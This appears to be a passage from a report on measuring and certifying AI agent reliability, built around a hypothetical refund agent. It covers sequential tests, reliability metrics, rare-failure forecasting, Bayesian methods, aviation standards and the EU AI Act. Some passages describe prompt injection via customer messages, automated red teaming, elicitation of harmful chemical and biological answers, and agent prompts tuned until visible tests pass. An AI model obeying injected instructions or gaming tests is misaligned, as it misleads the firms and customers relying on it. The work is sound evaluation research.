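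*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Wald's sequential test to AI agents. In one example, the agent should succeed 90% of the time, and the test has to detect a fall to 80%. Bhardwaj puts the fixed test at about 109 runs and the sequential test at an average of 52 if the agent is sound and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 appears to be a mistake, since Bhardwaj's own formula gives about 54 runs in both cases, which is still about half as many as the fixed test needs.

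*AgentAssay* also replaces the usual two verdicts with three. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate and compares it with the required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes rates on both sides, the result is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds 90% of the time:

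| Successes | Approximate interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83–95% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% | Pass |

A simple comparison would have passed the agent after 50 runs, because 90% is more than 85%. The refund firm's requirement is stricter, so it needs more cases. Five failures in 1,000 requests give an interval of 0.2% to 1.2% for the failure rate, which is inconclusive because the 1% limit falls inside it. Ten failures in 2,000 give 0.3% to 0.9%, which is a pass. After an inconclusive result, the firm can test more cases or release the agent on a smaller scale, but it has not yet shown that the failure rate is below the limit.

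Bhardwaj claims much larger savings from another technique, which condenses the log of each run into a short list of numbers and checks whether those numbers have shifted between versions. In experiments with five models and 7,605 runs, it detected changes with 86% power where a pass-or-fail comparison had none. The technique can help the refund firm notice that an agent has changed, but not establish its failure rate. An agent's habits can change without it making more mistakes, and an agent whose habits haven't changed may still be making the same mistakes as before.

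### Comparing two agents

Choosing between agents can take even more runs than approving one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied this problem in September 2026 for agents recovering from a failed step. The agent could retry the step, verify the current result or hand the task to a replacement. Xu and colleagues certify one action as the best only if its lead is larger than the combined margin of error. With three actions and a 5% chance of error, their formula requires roughly

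9.6/gap²

runs of each action, where the gap is the difference in success rates. A gap of 40 percentage points requires about 60 runs, a gap of 10 points about 960, and a gap of 5 points about 3,800. In their simulations, 128 runs of each action certified the winner 97.9% of the time when the gap was 40 points. When it was 6 points, even 512 runs did so less than 0.1% of the time. Gaps of 5 to 10 points are typical in agent experiments, so certifying a best action usually takes hundreds or thousands of runs of each one.

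This certificate is deliberately cautious, and ordinary methods need fewer runs. Bhardwaj's formula for detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires about 215 runs of each version. But the number of runs needed grows quickly when failures are rare. The same formula would require about 12,300 requests per agent to distinguish a 0.5% failure rate from a 0.8% rate. If the refund firm is choosing between two such agents, it would do better to check that both rates are below 1% and pick the cheaper agent.

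Xu and colleagues also found that repeated tests can consistently pick the same action even when it rarely succeeds. With one model, separate rounds of testing agreed on the best action 85% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The rounds agreed because every action had failed, so all the actions tied at zero. Comparing two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produces the same pattern of winners as comparing two with rates of 20% and 10%, so a tester who records only the winner cannot tell these cases apart.

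### Why one run per task misleads

Most benchmarks run each task once and report the share of successes. Two agents can both score 90% on such a benchmark but differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose the first always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on 90% of tasks and the second on only about 43% (0.9^8). The first agent is much easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it can't do and give them to people.

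Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that a single success rate leaves out.

| Dimension | Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
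| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | How much survives when the instruction has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
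| | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are when they happen |

The outcome measure scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2q − 1)², where *q* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. Similarly, an agent that performs equally poorly under all conditions gets full marks on the robustness measures. The firm therefore needs the ordinary success rate as well.

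Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA.

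The dimensions improved unevenly. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, which often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, yet many did worse when the instructions were reworded. This weakness is important for the refund firm because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

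The newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and for some models it was worse. This limits how much clerks can rely on an agent's confidence to decide which refunds to check. In customer service, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent with medium violations on 2% of tasks and an agent with serious violations on 1% therefore both score 0.99. A firm that cannot tolerate any serious violation should look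 at the number of serious violations.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold, and a language model judged the violations. A different scaffold might change the scores considerably. There are also few tasks, so even an agent that made no mistakes on the 26 airline tasks could have a failure rate as high as about 11%.

### When trials are not independent

Running the same task several times doesn't get around that limit. Suppose the refund agent always fails on 0.5% of requests, such as those with two discount codes, and never fails on the rest. The firm tests it on 100 requests, 30 times each. There is a 61% chance that the 100 include none of the requests it fails on, in which case all 3,000 runs succeed. The zero-failure rule would then put the failure rate below 0.1%, when it is actually 0.5%. If the firm tested 3,000 different requests instead, the agent would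 almost certainly fail at least once.

Repeating the same requests is therefore the right way to measure consistency, but measuring the failure rate requires new ones. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) recommends 10 to 50 runs of each test for agents in production, which is sensible for finding unstable behaviour. However, a firm that spent its whole budget on repeats would test only a few requests thoroughly and learn little about the others.

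Separate requests can also share a cause of failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several ways this happens. A self-driving car may make a series of mistakes when conditions suddenly change, and a program whose internal state becomes corrupt may keep failing until someone restarts it. With an AI agent, the shared cause might be a slow database or a faulty update from the model's supplier.

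For example, the refund agent might mishandle 40% of requests on the one day in 20 when the order system is overloaded, and none on other days. Its overall failure rate would be 2%, twice the limit. If the firm runs all its test cases on a single day, the agent has a 95% chance of showing no failures. If the firm runs five cases a day for 60 days, that chance falls to about 6%. Spreading the test over time adds little to the computing cost, but it delays the release. The firm could get much of the benefit sooner by testing the agent with a deliberately overloaded copy of the order system.

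Salako and Zhao show that assuming that trials are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic, though in some cases the claim remains safe. They also find that a system with no failures sometimes deserves less confidence than one with a few. A long run without failures could come from a reliable system, or from one that alternates between long good and bad spells and happened to be tested during a good one. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely. Even so, each failure normally adds a lot to the testing needed.

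### When test requests differ from real ones

The failure rate in a test applies to real use only if the test requests are a fair sample of real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that no method existed for converting a result from one setting to another. The refund firm can draw a random sample from its records of past requests, but a firm launching a new service has to guess what its customers will ask.

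The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends that test cases reflect the system's actual purpose, cover all relevant topics and difficulty levels, and include how people really use it, such as by asking vague or malicious questions. It suggests listing the categories first and choosing cases from each. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives rare categories more weight than they have in real use, so the firm has to adjust the result.

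| Type of request | Failures in the test | Failure rate | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 1 of 500 | 0.2% | 90% |
| Part of an order | 20 of 500 | 4% | 10% |

The raw failure rate in this test is 2.1%, which would lead the firm to hold the agent. Weighted by the real shares, the rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4%, or about 0.6%, which is good enough for release. The firm could reduce the agent's failures further by sending partial refunds to clerks. If the agent kept handling them and they grew to 30% of requests, the overall rate would rise to about 1.3%, even though the agent had not changed.

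A test also loses its value as a sample once developers have used it to improve the agent. Rehan had one AI coding agent write tests from a specification, hid some of them, and had a second coding agent rewrite the tested agent's prompt until it passed the visible ones. Across four kinds of agent, the successful versions passed every visible test but failed 3% of the hidden ones. When Rehan changed the specifications and repeated the process, the successful versions again passed every visible test but failed 22% of the hidden ones. The refund firm should keep its final test cases away from the developers and replace any they have seen.

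The answers in a test can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy significantly and made them look much better calibrated, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. If 1% of the refund firm's answer key is wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time, which is enough to reach a 1% limit.

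Even a random sample of last year's requests may not represent the requests an AI system will receive, because customers wrote last year's to human clerks. They may write differently to a machine, and some will try to deceive it. A customer who finds wording that produces an undeserved refund can reuse it and share it with others, so a request that was one in 100,000 last year could become common within a week. The zero-failure rule is valid only if failing requests turn up by chance, so it gives no protection against people who look for them.

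## Evidence about failures too rare or severe to wait for in trials

Random trials are an inefficient way to learn about rare failures, because the agent handles most requests correctly and each success adds little to what the firm knows. Four methods can help the refund firm learn more from each trial, either by searching for failures before customers encounter them or by combining the trials with other information.

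| Method | What the tester needs | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode analysis and stress testing | A list of ways the system can fail | Specific faults to repair | No failure rate |
| Weighted simulation | The frequency of each situation in real use | A failure rate for the operating envelope | Wrong or missing frequencies |
| Forecasting | A measure of how close each query comes to failure | An estimate of the worst case among many more queries | Dangerous kinds of query may be absent from the test |
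| Conservative Bayesian inference | A justified belief about the failure rate before testing | A confidence level, often after fewer trials | The belief may carry most of the conclusion |

### Listing failures and provoking them

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes how the analyst considers the ways each component can fail and predicts the effects. The method is much older than current AI, and *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a US Department of Defense procedure for it from 1980.

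Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI with a table of 12 failure modes, giving the causes, warning signs and controls for each. They look for failures at four levels. The refund agent might misread a request (a component failure), retry a payment without limit (a failure of its working loop) or pay more than its authority allows (a failure of conduct). If several agents shared the work, one might leave a vital fact out of its summary for the next (a network failure). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail together.

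A common way to rank the failures is to score the severity of each one and the difficulty of detecting it from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores. Many engineers also score likelihood, but for a new system this is mostly a guess. The refund firm's list might begin like this:

| Failure | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product | How to provoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message | 9 | 7 | 63 | Hide instructions in test messages |
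| Pays a refund twice | 5 | 8 | 40 | Make the payment tool time out just after it pays |
| Applies last year's policy | 4 | 6 | 24 | Leave the old policy among the documents the agent searches |
| Refuses a valid refund | 3 | 2 | 6 | Word valid requests in unusual ways |

Paying a customer twice scores high on detection because few customers will complain about it. Multiplying the scores can mislead, however. A failure that would bankrupt the firm but is easy to notice might score 10 for severity and 2 for detection, and the product of 20 is lower than the one for applying an old policy. The firm should therefore test the most severe failures even when their combined score is low.

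In a stress test, the firm deliberately creates the conditions in the last column. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to make failures appear sooner: running more tasks in a given time, feeding the system corrupted or hostile inputs, and disturbing its surroundings, for example with a tool that crashes or returns a wrong value. Testers can also vary several conditions together, since an agent may cope with a slow database and a vague request separately but fail when it faces both. Testers should record whether the task succeeded and whether the agent or its controls detected the problem and recovered.

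Few developers of agents seem to do this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered requirements such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those concerned security. Testing resilience requires injecting faults, which current agent software rarely makes easy. Huo and colleagues also found no shared list of faults covering every part of an agent, and no accepted measure of when a set of tests is complete. The firm can therefore show which failures it tested for, but not that they include all the important ones.

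A stress test measures how often an agent fails under dangerous conditions, but not how often it will fail in production, because the tester chooses how often those conditions occur. Suppose the firm makes the payment tool time out in 200 runs and the agent pays twice in 40 of them, or 20% of timeouts. At 100,000 requests a year, that means about 20 double payments a year if timeouts affect one request in 1,000, and about 200 if they affect one in 100.

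Automated red teaming, in which a program attacks a system to find its failures, has the same limitation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such programs concentrate on prompts that have already caused trouble. They show how a model can fail, but not how likely a user is to make it fail. A search may also find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or miss a common one because it tried the wrong prompts.

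### Simulating the operating envelope

To turn results like these into a rate, the firm needs to know how often each situation occurs. It could weight the results for whole and partial orders by their two known shares, but an operating envelope may contain thousands of combinations of conditions.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a way to model these combinations, using automatic trains as the main example. The tester lists what can occur in the envelope, such as types of track, signals, weather and people, and divides each property into classes, such as strong and weak wind. The tester then estimates how often each class occurs and how the properties depend on one another, and software uses these estimates to calculate the probability of every combination. The tester draws combinations at random according to their probability, turns each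 into a concrete case, usually in a simulator, and counts the failures.

The dependencies can change the result considerably. Suppose 10% of refund requests concern part of an order, and the order system is overloaded for 5% of requests. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.5% of requests. But if overloads happen mostly after big sales, when 30% of requests concern part of an order, they coincide in 1.5%. A model that ignored the connection would include this difficult combination only a third as often as it should.

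Wiesbrock's rule for how finely to divide the envelope is to continue until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. The number of cases then follows from a standard formula. If *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* is the rate the tester expects, the test needs

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the permitted chances of a false hold and a false release, and are both 1.645 if each chance is 5%. With a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, the refund firm needs about 3,100 cases. A train that may miss no more than one person in a million, and is expected to miss half as many, needs about 32 million. A simulator makes each case cheaper but does not reduce this number.

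Testers need fewer trials if they test rare, dangerous classes more often than they occur and then correct for their frequency. If timeouts affect one request in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 requests will include about ten timeouts and two double payments. With only two failures, the true rate of double payments could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.07%. If the firm instead forces 1,000 timeouts and sees 200 double payments, the estimated rate is 20% × 0.1%, or 0.02%, with a margin of error of about an eighth of that figure either way. Testers can reweight old results in the same way, although Wiesbrock warns that they must also recalculate the statistical significance.

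An acceptable average failure rate can hide a severe problem for one group. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, yet the train misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. The tester should apply the limit to each group separately.

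All these results depend on the estimated frequencies. If timeouts affect one request in 100, the true rate of double payments is ten times the calculated one, however many timeouts the firm simulates. Wiesbrock concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly ever refine the classes systematically, but argues that any approximation is better than none. He reports experiments in which even rough models did better than spreading tests evenly over the combinations. This defence is good for common failures but weaker for rare ones, because the model gives any situation that nobody listed a probability of zero, so the simulator will never produce it.

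Simulation also becomes imprecise if failures are rare and the tester doesn't know which class contains them. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, has this problem. Their own method approaches the failure in stages. The tester runs a set of random prompts, scores the severity of each response and keeps the worst tenth, for example. Small random changes to those prompts produce a new set, from which the tester rejects any that fall below the same severity. The tester repeats this until many of the responses are severe enough to count as failures. Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1, so if 40 of 200 responses are failures after three stages, the estimate is

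0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 40/200 = 0.02%

This takes roughly 800 runs, while random testing would need 5,000 runs to find one such failure on average.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and looked for responses that waste computing through excessive length or, in the ten open-weight models, repetition. They built the prompts from random points in another model's numerical map of word fragments, so the prompts don't resemble real requests. The estimates also changed substantially with the choice of that other model. They therefore present the estimates as a common scale for comparing models, not as failure rates in deployment. The method also works only for failures that develop by degrees, such as excessive length. An agent may pay the wrong customer without first showing a milder form of the error.

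### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows a specified behaviour. For example, a customer's message that persuades the refund agent to pay an undeserved refund in three of every 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.3%. A tester who tried the message once would probably record a success and not see how close it came to causing a failure, which the elicitation probability measures.

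The highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of queries, since a larger set is more likely to include an unusually dangerous one. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

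They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest test scores, then extend the line. The score that one query in *n* should exceed is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −log *p* by a constant factor, which is 2 in the table's invented example.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
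| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures here, but the worst of 100,000 queries would probably succeed about one time in ten.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models, two of them without safety training, would give a particular harmful answer. They calculated this directly from the model's word probabilities, without generating thousands of responses. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets, and compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

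| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a dangerous threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The straight-line forecasts underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. An underestimate could lead to a false release.

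The forecasts covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue beyond that, but did not check it against millions or billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't cover attackers who change their queries as they learn what works.

Measuring elicitation probabilities is harder when many different responses would count as failures, because the tester has to generate and check responses. Jones and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and at least 100 responses to each. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. At $0.44 a run, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 messages would cost the refund firm $44,000, and 100 attempts would still usually produce no failures for a message with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

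Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost through importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, then generate responses from that version. Each harmful response counts in proportion to

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

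If the real model is 10,000 times less likely to give a particular harmful response than the model that generated it, that response counts as 0.0001 of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce about the same estimates, and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The tester needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a firm that rents a model through an online service cannot use the method.

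Angell and colleagues also show why testing each query once is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took its single most likely response, but to 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses to each. Wording also had a large effect. With the model Phi-4, an ordinary rewording of one harmful question raised its elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%. Their estimates accurately forecast the highest elicitation probability among unseen queries, but this was fairly easy to forecast. They split 25 rewordings of each question at random between the test and deployment sets, so almost every question in the deployment set also appeared in the test set, worded differently.

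Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) put Jones and colleagues' method to a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 prompts, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set, so keeping deployment within three orders of magnitude of the test does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

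Schwarzer and Niekum trace the problem to the assumptions that the highest scores continue along a straight line and that the test includes the kinds of query that will be most dangerous in deployment. Suppose one message in 20,000 uses a trick that nearly always fools the refund agent. A test of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of missing it, but the agent will receive about five such messages a year. The ordinary messages contain no evidence of the trick, so no forecast based on them can predict it.

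They propose training the model further so that its riskiest responses are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this extra training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the highest risk about as much as training directly for safety did. Only someone who can retrain the model can do this, so the refund firm's better option is to include in its test every kind of trick its failure analysis has identified. These additions will distort the forecast unless the firm corrects for how common each trick is.

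### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

A tester may have good reasons to trust a system before any trials begin. Bayesian inference can include these, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few testers know enough to justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement the tester can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our design goal". Many priors fit that statement, so the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion when updated with the test results.

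Zhao and colleagues work this out for a self-driving car. They want to show with 95% confidence that the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate. The company aims to make the car 100 times safer than that, and before road testing it is 90% confident that it has succeeded.

If the car then drives without a death, the worst prior contains only two possibilities. One is a car that exactly meets the goal, because a safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record and would therefore raise confidence further. The other is a car just worse than the human rate. It makes the claim false, but is less likely than any more dangerous car to reveal itself by causing a death. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal, *p* the claimed limit and *n* the number of miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

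θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, while the zero-failure rule, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, along with other results from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
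| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | None |

If the firm is already 80% confident that the refund agent's failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, it needs 173 requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The zero-failure rule requires 299.

A failure during the test greatly increases the mileage this method requires. After one death, showing that a car causes no more than 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 1.15 billion miles under an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. It takes 3.88 billion miles under the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence in the goal. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the design goal, however long the test, because the tester has stated no belief about failure rates below that goal.

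The apparently neutral prior in that comparison contains strong assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tasks a program must complete without failure before there is a 99% chance that it will complete the next 46. The number is 4,602 with the neutral prior. It rises to 46,861 when they keep only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate and assume the worst within each range. Most of the original reduction in testing therefore came from details of the prior that a tester would struggle to justify.

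A prior is conservative only for the question the tester asks. The worst prior for the claim that a failure rate is below a limit differs from the worst one for the average failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that substituting one for the other gives results that are too optimistic. Like the zero-failure rule, the calculation also assumes that miles are independent.

The main objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In the car example, a car with a death rate just above the human rate would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the test is weak evidence. It raises the company's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and a company that set its prior at 95% could skip the road test. Salako and Muhammad accept that for extremely reliable systems the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result.

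Zhao and colleagues reply that the method at least makes the belief explicit, so that others can challenge it, and adds no hidden assumptions. They also say the belief should come from evidence. For example, a car might have a simple safety system, with no machine learning, that can bring it to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods, and records of similar systems can show how often those that passed the checks later proved faulty. If no such evidence exists, the method can show that the claim cannot feasibly be supported. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have used it to identify cases where road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the required reliability.

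This answers the charge of concealment, but 90% confidence is still hard to justify. Under the zero-failure rule, a company would need records of 29 comparable systems, all of which met the goal, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems meet it. It would take about 27 billion miles without a death to confirm from road records alone that one car met this goal, so the company would have to rely almost entirely on its checks of the safety system. The refund firm can do better, because it can confirm a failure rate of 0.1% in about 3,000 requests. If it or its supplier has tested many similar agents that thoroughly, the results could justify a strong prior for the next one.

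## Certification and audit: matching the evidence to the possible harm

Airline passengers and job applicants cannot test the software that flies their plane or rejects their application, so they depend on rules about how much evidence someone else must gather. To balance the cost of that evidence against the possible harm, most regulators sort systems into tiers by the worst harm a failure could do, then demand more evidence, or more independent evidence, for the higher tiers. The refund firm reasoned similarly when it set a stricter test for a costlier false release, but tiering replaces each firm's own estimate of that cost with a few fixed classes.

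### Aviation's software levels

DO-178C, completed in 2011, is the main standard that aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use to approve software for commercial aircraft. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Some objectives require independence, meaning the person who checks an item cannot be the person who wrote it.

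| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much higher crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
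| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but requires 12 more independent checks, so its extra protection comes mostly from who does the checking. The largest drop in work is between Levels C and D, with 36 fewer objectives at Level D. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to argue that a failure would be minor instead of major.

Meeting all 71 of the standard's objectives shows that people specified, wrote and checked the software carefully, but it does not establish a failure rate. Regulators have little alternative at the top level, because no practical test can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

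This approach relies on traceability, which means developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. A language model has no line of code for "refuse refunds after 30 days", so nobody can trace that requirement through the model. The approach is better suited to the ordinary software around the model. For example, the refund firm's $500 payment limit is a single requirement implemented in a few lines of code, which a second programmer could check completely.

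### The EU AI Act's classes

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by their use. It bans some uses and sets requirements for high-risk systems, whose providers must demonstrate compliance through a conformity assessment. Other systems need no such assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI in products, such as medical devices, whose own safety laws already require an outside assessment. The other covers listed uses, including biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure.

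The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules on who carries out the assessment. An outside assessor under the Act is called a notified body.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
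| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out a self-assessment in which the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and reviews its design and development process.

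The severity of a failure therefore only partly determines how independent the evidence must be. Even a hiring system that could wrongly reject thousands of applicants would need no outside assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Jacobs and colleagues also argue that the Act's rules for products neglect risks specific to AI because they borrow their classification from older product laws, and they question whether the procedures in those laws suit AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises assessors, so they know the system well but also have a professional stake in it. The European Union kept the borrowed procedures when it amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new text, manufacturers need not choose an outside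 assessor merely because a product contains high-risk AI.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table combines the amendment's dates with those in a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
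| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

As of early December 2026, no provider yet has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Most systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early. Cooley's list of high-risk uses does not include retail refunds, so the refund firm would probably only have to tell customers they are dealing with AI. It would have to decide for itself how much evidence it needs before deployment.

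### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case can help organise that decision. It is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three elements: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which is a record that establishes facts, such as a test result; and an argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety engineers call a doubt that would break this reasoning a defeater.

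Suppose the refund firm's main claim is that, over the next year, the agent will save more than it loses on written English requests and will not reveal one customer's data to another. The firm argues that this follows from four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests | 10 failures in 2,000 requests, drawn at random from last year's | The answer key contains mistakes, or customers write differently to a machine |
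| Wrong refunds cannot exceed $20,000 a day | Tests of the limit in the payment system | The agent can also issue vouchers, which the limit does not cover |
| Customers cannot obtain each other's data | The order system releases only the records of the customer who has logged in | The agent also searches old emails, which contain other customers' addresses |
| The firm will release the same agent that it tested | Version records for the model, prompt and tools | The supplier changes the model without notice |

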